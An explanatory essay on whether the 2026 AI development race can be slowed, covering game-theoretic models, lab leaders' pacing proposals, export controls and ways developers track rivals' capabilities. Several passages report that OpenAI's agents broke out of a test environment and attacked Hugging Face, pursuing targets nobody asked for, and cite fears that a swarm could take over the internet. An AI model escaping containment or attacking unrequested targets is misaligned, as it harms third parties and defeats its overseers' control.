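# Can the AI race be controlled, and does knowing your rivals help?

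## What an AI race is, and what it would mean to control it

Companies and states compete to build more capable artificial intelligence. This competition becomes an AI race when fear of being overtaken by a rival affects how fast a developer moves or how much care it takes over safety. For example, a company is racing if it drops a month of safety tests because a rival is about to release a model, but not if it releases its own model early because customers want it.

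Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a stricter definition in *Against racing to AGI*. They count an actor as racing only if its main aim is to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. AGI is AI that is at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. By this definition, they doubted in 2025 that a race was under way. The looser definition also covers a developer that skimps on safety only to keep its place in the market.

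A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds AI systems at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Computing power would be easier to count than capability, but it is a misleading measure. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a December 2026 report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. A cut-off at 10^26 operations would therefore exclude most of the models a leading company released that year.

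At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the strongest models, and xAI and Meta compete with them. Chinese companies such as Alibaba are behind, but observers disagree about how far. A July Axios article, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, described Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as closing the gap. In September, the newsletter writer Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China was too far behind to threaten the American lead.

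### Pacing, pausing and three kinds of control

A pause is a complete stop to advancing capabilities for a time. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast they advance so that safety work can keep up. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) define both terms precisely in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, each of two firms chooses a speed from zero (pausing) to one (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed between zero and one. Pacing keeps the more advanced firm's capability at the threshold, so if the threshold moves at 0.4, a pacing firm that has reached it also moves at 0.4.

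In the model, a firm that has passed the threshold may have to pause until safety catches up. The danger continues during the pause because the firm's existing systems are still more advanced than anyone knows how to make safe. Real safety research has no measure of where this threshold lies, so pacing is much easier to define than to carry out.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the word in roughly this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), one of several calls to slow down that year, he wrote that pacing does not mean halting the training of models. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he again asked for a slower pace but rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

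Controlling the AI race, as distinct from controlling the AI systems it produces, can mean at least three things. One is that a single developer can slow down without simply falling behind. Whether it can depends a good deal on how large a loss it could withstand. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) argued that a state able to survive a rival's cheating need not act on the first ambiguous sign of menace and can wait to see what the rival does. Opponents of a crash program to build the American hydrogen bomb similarly thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to let the Soviet Union go ahead for a while. The program's advocates thought that catastrophe would follow. A frontier developer with a long lead has a similar margin, and its managers can disagree in the same way about whether it is wide enough.

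Control can also mean that several developers can slow down together, each accepting a limit because the others do, or that governments can impose a slower pace through domestic law and international agreements. One of these abilities can exist without the others. For example, an American statute could bind every company in California but not Alibaba. Amodei's plan of September 2026 follows a similar order, from one company to the industry to governments, although its first step doesn't slow anyone down. In that step, a company gives independent assessors, called embedded evaluators, employee-like access, which would let outsiders check a later promise to slow down.

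In each of these senses, control is an ability, so a developer can have it while still moving at full speed. The 1,171 employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked for this ability. They said that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of frontier development as a whole.

### Two games that look alike

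Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show whether good information could relieve that pressure. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would each rather sit together than sit alone at their favorite. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. The concept identifies which outcomes would last once reached, but it doesn't predict which one the friends will reach. An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone in it.

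In this example, two developers, A and B, can each slow down or race. The numbers below are invented. Higher is better, and A's result comes first in each pair.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B slows, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by slowing. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 2 by slowing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both race and get 4, although each would get 6 if both slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story of two prisoners who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the puzzle in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, pursued game theory for its possible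 use in nuclear strategy.

Now suppose that slow development is safe, but that if one or both developers race, there is an even chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. This halves the expected payoffs whenever anyone races and leaves the two 6s unchanged.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 6, 6 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B races, A should still race, since 2 is more than 1. But if B slows, A now does better by slowing too, because a half chance of 8 is worth 4, less than a safe 6. Both racing and both slowing are equilibria, and both developers prefer the second. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves his post to chase a hare. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when the risk of disaster exceeds one in four.

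More elaborate models show the same switch between games. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh find that when risk is low relative to the profit from further development, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. When risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. Roussel and colleagues model two states deciding whether to race toward superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields. They assume that a state that races runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Which game the states are in depends on how bad they think losing control of the technology would be, compared with the value of winning safely. If losing control matters little by comparison, racing is the only stable outcome. If it matters more, a mutual pause is also stable, provided each side trusts the other to keep to it. Roussel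 and colleagues judge that there is limited room for such a pause at present.

An AI race could be harder to control than a prisoner's dilemma if both sides prefer racing to mutual restraint. In the game that volunteers played for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn more in each round than two safe ones, an order of payoffs that game theorists call Deadlock. Only the risk of losing everything makes joint restraint worthwhile. Over the whole race, two safe players expect 59 points each, while two unsafe players each expect 68 points multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Below a risk of about 13 percent, both do better by racing than by holding back together, so leaders who judge the danger to be that small have no reason to negotiate joint restraint.

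### Why the difference matters

Suppose A visibly slows down first, and B then decides. In the assurance game, B gets 6 by slowing and 4 by racing, so it slows too. A can foresee this and safely go first. In the prisoner's dilemma, B gets 6 by slowing and 8 by racing, so it races, and A, foreseeing this, never slows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same contrast for games in which players move in turn, where visible moves resolve the stag hunt but not the prisoner's dilemma. So where the assurance game is the right description, knowing what a rival is doing can be enough, without a court or treaty to punish cheating. A prisoner's dilemma needs something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty, which repeated play can supply. Jervis points out that players who expect to keep meeting indefinitely have a reason to cooperate as long as the others do, but a player can only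 respond to cheating it can see.

When A cannot see what B is doing, it has to bet. In the second table, slowing is the better bet if A thinks the chance that B will slow is above one third. If the risk of disaster is 30 percent instead of 50 percent, racing alone is more tempting, and A needs to be about 78 percent sure that B will slow. Good information about a rival is therefore most valuable when the danger is just large enough to make restraint worthwhile.

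Axios called the developers' position a classic prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer if all slow down, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. Both statements are equally true of an assurance game. The two games differ in whether a developer would still race if it knew that its rivals had slowed, and there is a little direct testimony on that. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, recounts that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so," which is the answer of someone in an assurance game. Amodei said that he would prefer such a pause, which fits either game, and added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In a pure assurance game, an agreement would depend more on evidence that rivals had slowed than on enforcement.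 However, public remarks are not binding, and a chief executive's investors may not share his preferences.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race between states. They argue that its defenders overrate the prize, since the first state to build AGI may not be able to dominate the rest, and underrate the risks the winner shares with everyone else. Both arguments lower the value of racing alone, the 8 in the first table. Nobody has measured these values, and it is easy to overlook one of the outcomes. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author weighed what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, and recommended building, but he never considered the case in which neither did.

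The two sides may value the outcomes differently. A might have the values in the second table and B those in the first, perhaps because B's leaders think the danger is exaggerated. B will then race whatever A does. If A knows this, it will race too, though it would have slowed down alongside a rival that shared its fears. If A is wrong and B does share its fears, both sides race when both would have preferred to slow down.

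### What there is to know about a rival

"Knowing your rivals" can mean several things, and a developer may know some of them without the others. The most basic is knowing that a rival exists, because an agreement among all the known frontier developers is worth little if a secret state project is at work outside it. The next is knowing how capable the rival is, including what its unreleased systems can do, because that determines who leads and by how much.

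Two developers with equally good models may be improving at different speeds, and a slowdown would show up as a drop in speed. In November 2026 the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems and their risks, reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic had let METR's researchers see internal data and interview staff, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic then redacted much of the report, partly because it feared giving competitors a roadmap.

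A rival's preferences are harder to establish. They determine which of the two tables describes its side, and so whether it would answer restraint with restraint. Even a rival that wants a mutual slowdown may not keep its word, because a government can sincerely promise one and then lose office. Jervis observed that leaders committed to the status quo cannot bind their successors to it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh make a related distinction between transparency, which is how quickly a firm sees that its rival has stopped, and trust, which is how likely it thinks the rival is to be rational rather than the kind that never stops. An evaluator inside a rival's offices could report that training had slowed this month, but the developer reading the report would still have to work out whether the rival wanted a truce or had run short of chips.

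## Whether the race is already out of control

During 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies said publicly that development should slow down, while their companies kept releasing stronger models. The year's events suggest that some kinds of control over the race have been lost but others remain, though nearly all of these events concern American companies.

### What the developers asked for

Hassabis and Amodei spoke together in January at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could get things right, but that it would require coordination. Amodei thought AI might surpass people at everything within one or two years and wished it would take the five to ten that Hassabis expected. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told Amodei he could just slow down. According to the World Economic Forum's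 transcript, he replied that he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. He said that if America stopped selling them chips, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident that they could work that out.

Hassabis said "I think so" when asked about a universal pause, but not on the panel he shared with Amodei. On that panel, Amodei spoke only of a slower pace. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* attributes "I would prefer that", a remark about AI taking longer to arrive, to Amodei, but the Forum's transcript attributes it to Hassabis. The evidence of support for a pause if everyone joined is therefore clearer for Hassabis than for Amodei.

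On June 4 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Jack Clark, a co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who heads its research institute. They reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. If the trend went far enough, it would end in recursive self-improvement, with AI systems building more capable successors with little or no human involvement. They supported a slowdown conditionally, writing that it would probably be good if it worked but could leave everyone less safe if it merely let the least cautious developers catch up (the passage appears in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*).

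Anthropic's conditions for a pause required several well-resourced labs to agree, with rules on what would start and end it and who would oversee it, according to CNA's *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development*. Anthropic also wanted developers to be able to verify that rivals had stopped. A company that paused alone would mainly give the lead to a competitor. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, OpenAI had taken a different position the day before, arguing that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules.

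The staff statement *Pacing the Frontier* followed on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The signatories asked only that Washington back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

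A copy of the website from July 28 lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reported 1,224 the next day, and the software developer Simon Willison reported 1,324 by August 2. Nearly half of those on the July 28 list worked at Anthropic. Mowshowitz reproduced an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but xAI was missing.

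The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the signatories agreed on less than their number suggests. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought that survival depended on coordinating to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a well-researched plan to one improvised in a crisis. Dylan Moore of OpenAI did not want the United States to slow while its competitors advanced. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. From outside the companies, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, complained that the wording was far too soft. He wrote that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about it the way experts disagree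 about AI.

Amodei went further on September 12, writing that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Mowshowitz had read an earlier Amodei essay as ruling out any serious slowdown because others would go ahead regardless. Amodei's first reason for slowing down was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, could greatly reduce the danger.

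Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recorded when rival executives replied to the Anthropic CEO's call for a slowdown. Musk, who runs the former xAI, wrote "Dario is right" after an hour. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed by 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Hassabis, by then the chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct. Altman also promised to admit embedded evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later qualified his support, saying that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

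Companies kept releasing new models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Their dealings with investors were more mixed. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing in the same week as its June proposal, shortly after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Infobae reported on a further securities filing in October. But Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

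### Who has actually stopped anything

A single developer can stop, at least briefly. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On September 3 it released GPT-6 Astra, with large gains in science, coding and cybersecurity, so it evidently remained among the leaders despite the pause. However, OpenAI was responding to a failure in its own systems, which is easier to justify to investors than holding back a model that seems to work. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

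There is less evidence that several developers can slow down together. The September replies set a shared direction, but they set no limit or date and didn't define "slow". Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult and would need the government's support. Four leaders of rival companies agreed in public on the same day, which brings them closer to joint control than they were in January, but they haven't yet exercised any.

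The US government has stopped a frontier developer from supplying its most advanced models. On June 12 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners. Anthropic restored both models on July 1. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials then judged OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to have similar capabilities, and that OpenAI had to delay its full release and split it into restricted tiers. In October the legal publication Lawfare called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

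So the government can control American developers, at least where their products are concerned. The department needed no new statute, and one of the most valuable private companies in the world complied. But taking a model away from customers does not stop its developer from training the next one. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced capabilities into private systems that outsiders cannot examine. According to Nolan, the restrictions also came with few rules and little transparency. Pacing would need a standard that companies could know in advance and plan around.

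The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows almost nothing about whether the US can control foreign rivals. The Commerce Department can make it harder for Alibaba to buy chips, but it cannot order Alibaba to withdraw a model. Those nineteen days also did not test whether Chinese developers would show restraint if American developers did. In September, Berkowitz saw no sign that anyone in China was having a similar change of heart.

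### Four conclusions people draw

Those who think the race is already out of control can argue that anyone able to slow it has a strong reason not to act alone. The companies wait for their government to act, and the government holds back because of China. In July Axios reported that about 40 percent of the stock market depended on belief in AI's success, and that a record third of American wealth was in those same shares. A president who slowed AI could therefore shrink voters' savings before anyone saw a benefit. Open-weight models are even harder to control, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. And if AI keeps speeding up its own development, there will be less time to build the missing controls.

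This is a strong case, but it doesn't distinguish a government that can't control the race from one that chooses not to. The June withdrawal showed that the United States could stop a company, though it soon chose to let the company resume. A government that can act but prefers not to hasn't lost control in the way it would if companies ignored its orders. The remedy is also different, because persuasion or an election can change a government's preferences.

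On a more hopeful reading, the race is a coordination problem among a few players, most of whom have now said they want the same thing. The legislators behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to agree immediately on a pacing framework among themselves, in a letter the New York State Assembly (2026) published on September 4. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, thought coordination between American labs could be straightforward but was much more afraid of an arms race with China. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in both countries and at the various labs see that all the others also want to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to help create this common knowledge.

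Klingner's argument works in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma. The public statements of 2026 are some evidence of which game American leaders think they are in, but agreeing with an essay requires very little sacrifice. Altman's decision about the listing is better evidence because OpenAI gave something up.

People who oppose slowing rely on two arguments that are easy to confuse. One is that delay postpones AI's benefits. Amodei, who wants to slow down, illustrates this with his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delay does that kind of harm even if every country slows together. Tim Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, also take this harm seriously, but they think a limit on automated AI research need not slow innovation overall. Companies could move researchers and computing power to spreading existing AI, or to defenses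 against cyberattacks and engineered viruses. Their answer is persuasive for benefits that today's models can deliver, but less so for cures that would need more capable models.

The other argument, about China, applies only to a slowdown that China does not join. David Sacks, a former Trump official, was among those who argued in September that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote that the lead of American companies limits how much democracies can slow down, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed by more than that. If the lead is eight months, democracies can slow down by at most eight months on their own. Sacks and Amodei thus disagree about whether to use the lead to slow down, and nobody has established how large it is.

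A final objection is that talk of slowing down serves the companies already in front. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeals would look like "another bid for regulatory capture", or bending regulation in their own favor. There are good reasons for this suspicion. A company preparing to sell shares benefits from the idea that its product is powerful enough to alarm its own makers, and from rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. Willison noted that Anthropic was absent from a July letter defending open-weight models, and that it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the training of a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is one of the cheaper ways to catch up. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Even among the signatories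 of *Pacing the Frontier*, Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he opposed regulatory capture, and Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a slowdown concentrate power.

Pacing is an odd way to protect a leader, though, because a limit on the most advanced capabilities binds the leader first, while everyone behind can keep going until they reach it. Expensive licenses or a ban on distillation would protect incumbents more reliably. The charge therefore has to be judged separately for each rule. A company's motives don't settle whether the danger it describes is real, but they are a good reason to want evidence from people who own no shares in it. Amodei announced Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The decision goes a little way toward meeting Sacks's challenge.

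### Whether talk of a race creates one

An older objection is to the word "race" itself. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that describing AI development as a race for strategic advantage is dangerous whether or not the description is accurate. Leaders who believe they are in a race may cut corners on safety, and the risk of conflict between states may grow. Their rivals see this and hurry too, which makes the belief true. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to look for ways of presenting AI that would encourage countries to collaborate. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh challenged the common assumption that the United States and China were already racing each other to superintelligence.

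The objection is hard to sustain when applied to American companies in 2026. More than a thousand of their employees described the competitive pressure in a statement that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed. Choosing better words would not change the fact that these companies have competing products and investors who compare them.

The objection has more force between countries. When Amodei said at Davos that he couldn't slow down, he relied on a belief about what Chinese developers would do. If that belief is wrong, and Chinese leaders hold a similar belief about Americans, both sides could race even though both would rather slow down. Michael Thiessen, a Google engineer who signed the July statement, wrote that China had indicated a desire to collaborate on safety and governance. Such a stated desire is weak evidence, as is a confident assertion that the other side will never stop. If talk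 of an inevitable race makes leaders hurry, public statements that they would slow down together might make a slowdown easier, which is roughly what Schulman and Klingner hoped for.

### The facts that would settle it

Much of the disagreement comes down to a few facts, including how dangerous the race is. Soares described the experts as divided between those who put the chance of AI destroying civilization at 2 to 20 percent and those who put it above 90 percent. With the invented payoffs used earlier, restraint is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds 25 percent. Two leaders from opposite camps could therefore see different payoffs against the same rival and disagree about whether restraint is worthwhile.

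Another is how fast AI is accelerating its own development. Fist and Khan found conflicting evidence in August: Anthropic's tests suggested that progress had sped up with its recent models, while an index from the independent research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup. METR's November finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled supports the people who think time is short, though it covers only one company. If they are right, the case for emergency action by a single government, rather than waiting for a treaty, is stronger.

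For anyone worried about China, whether the United States can slow down depends on the size of its lead and on whether Chinese leaders would hold back too. A lead of several years would leave room for a long American slowdown even if they would not, but with a lead of a few months, a slowdown would depend almost entirely on their doing the same.

The hopeful reading also depends on developers being able to tell when a rival has stopped. Clark and Favaro made this a condition in June because a dishonest participant could use a joint slowdown to secretly get ahead. Customers can see within minutes that a product has been withdrawn, but outsiders may not notice a training run continuing in a data center.

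## How developers and governments learn who their rivals are and how far they have got

Developers learn about their rivals mostly from what those rivals sell, publish and build. A data center is visible from space long before anyone trains a model in it, but products provide later evidence, because a model can be months old before a customer first uses it. Only a spy or a stolen model could directly show how capable a rival's best unreleased system is.

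### Released models and their scores

Once a company sells access to a model, its rivals can test it the same day. The results show the minimum the company can do, since it may have something better in-house. Testers use benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The scores are least reliable for the strongest models. METR estimates the length of the programming tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). To make an estimate, METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues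 (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, described the same difficulty in measuring the research abilities of newer public models.

A developer's silence is even harder to interpret, because a company that has released nothing for four months may have slowed down, failed, or decided to keep its best model to itself.

### Disclosures and securities filings

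Companies rarely publish data about training, but in late 2026 three of them disclosed a measure called pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reported the loss as log-perplexity, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the piece of text that came next. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37 percent. The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics scored about 0.76, or 47 percent. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures showed competitors more clearly how far OpenAI had got, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

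Such figures are hard to compare because developers test on different texts and divide them into different units. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft avoided both problems by testing its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's text, with OpenAI's permission and in the same units, and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Anthropic published its own curve on December 4.

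Securities filings are more reliable in one respect, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Anthropic's prospectus of October 26 said that the company had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month. Because of that legal risk, the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, but it objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training starts. Filings are also written to protect the company. According to Mowshowitz, the same prospectus warned that Anthropic's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines."

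### Data centers, chips and power

Large data centers are difficult to hide because satellites can photograph their substations, transmission lines and long rows of cooling equipment. Epoch AI tracks the biggest sites by combining such images with building permits and company announcements. It estimates a site's power from the visible cooling equipment, and that power gives a rough limit on how many chips can run there. This evidence is available earlier than benchmark scores because data centers take months or years to build.

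Chip sales also help indicate how much computing power a rival has, but the buyer may not be the user. Chinese developers have rented computing power from data centers elsewhere in Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and the US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on such rentals. An analyst who counted only the chips inside China would have underestimated what Chinese companies could train.

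Satellite photographs also can't show what the chips are doing. A developer can use the same building to train a new model, run thousands of small experiments or answer customers' questions. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes Anthropic's own account of how it divides its computing power, which rivals could not have learned from satellite images.

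### Staff, spies and copied answers

A researcher who changes employers knows which methods worked and, perhaps more usefully, which expensive ones failed. That knowledge starts to go out of date once they leave. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists blog posts and San Francisco house parties among the other ways ideas spread. Staff can misjudge their own company's speed, so rivals who rely on what they say can be misled. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees put their productivity at up to 12 times what it would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

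Leaks to the press can occasionally reveal a slowdown. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that the Chinese developer Zhipu, also called Z.ai, had postponed releases because it could get fewer advanced chips. If the report is true, American companies learned from it that a rival had slowed down involuntarily.

State intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit insiders, so governments may know much more about their rivals than companies do. Outsiders can't judge how much more, because agencies usually publish conclusions without the evidence. On September 8 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap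 with US* (2026). Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would learn far more than distillation reveals, because they could run and test the model itself.

A company whose model is being distilled can also learn what its rivals are trying to improve. In February, Anthropic disclosed 16 million exchanges it attributed to Chinese companies. About 13 million were from MiniMax, which concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software largely by itself. Anthropic later attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, aimed at software engineering and long tasks, ChinaTalk reports. Anthropic's new defenses may have reduced the data distillers obtain by 90 to 99 percent. If the remaining distillers learn to disguise themselves better, Anthropic will learn less about what they are trying to improve.

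### How many competitors there are

Seth Baum's 2017 *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* found 45 projects in 30 countries. A 2020 update by Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum found 72 projects in 37 countries. Both surveys relied on published material such as papers and project websites, so they would have missed a secret project. They also included groups based on their stated aims, so a small academic team that hoped to build general intelligence was listed whether or not it had any prospect of doing so.

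Counting only the companies that can afford to build a cutting-edge model gives a much shorter list. In the second quarter of 2026, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* estimated that only five companies had been able to spend the billions of dollars required, and that three of them had achieved little with the money. That count was informal and soon out of date. By September, Meta and SpaceXAI, the former xAI, had models that ranked above the best Chinese one, according to The Korea Times. The newspaper's account of the leading Chinese developers covers Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Microsoft's loss figure suggests that it belongs on the list too, at least for pretraining. That makes about ten companies at or near the frontier, few enough for each to watch all the others.

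### Whether a project could stay secret

The list might still be missing a project that nobody outside has heard of. The size of a training run is a less reliable sign of such a project than it used to seem, because *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives low figures for the computation used to train Claude. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second, but perhaps only 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed, would occupy about 32,000 chips for three months. With cooling, they would draw roughly 45 megawatts, so the facility could pass for an ordinary data center. Leading companies now build one-gigawatt sites, which draw more than twenty times as much.

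Getting such a run to succeed takes much more. The developer needs computing power for experiments and failed attempts, and researchers who know what to try. A newcomer could save effort by distilling a leading model, but making millions of queries might expose the newcomer. It could also recruit experienced people, but their sudden silence would be noticeable. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred in 1942 that the Americans had a secret nuclear program partly because their physicists had stopped publishing on fission.

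An unknown group starting from nothing would probably reveal itself through its chip purchases, recruitment or queries before it reached the frontier. A secret program inside a known developer is far easier to hide, because the developer already has an innocent explanation for its chips, staff and electricity use. A government could set one up by taking over part of a company's data center, without building anything new. So a complete list of companies would not rule out a secret project.

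### What hardware can and cannot reveal

Estimating a rival's capability from its hardware means going from buildings to chips, from chips to the amount of computing used in training, and from there to what the model can do. Roughly,

effective compute = operations performed × efficiency of the algorithms

A developer that triples its efficiency can train an equally capable model with a third of the operations, without any visible change to its buildings.

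Kaplan reported that outside estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, and that improved algorithms had produced most of the recent gains. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same points in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He thought progress could speed up further as AI takes over more algorithmic research, even if training runs barely grew. Since June, Anthropic has proposed that regulators lower the threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. McCandlish expected this to bring in more Claude models than rivals' models, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. He added that the company has no access to their training data, so even one of the best-informed competitors can only estimate its rivals' efficiency.

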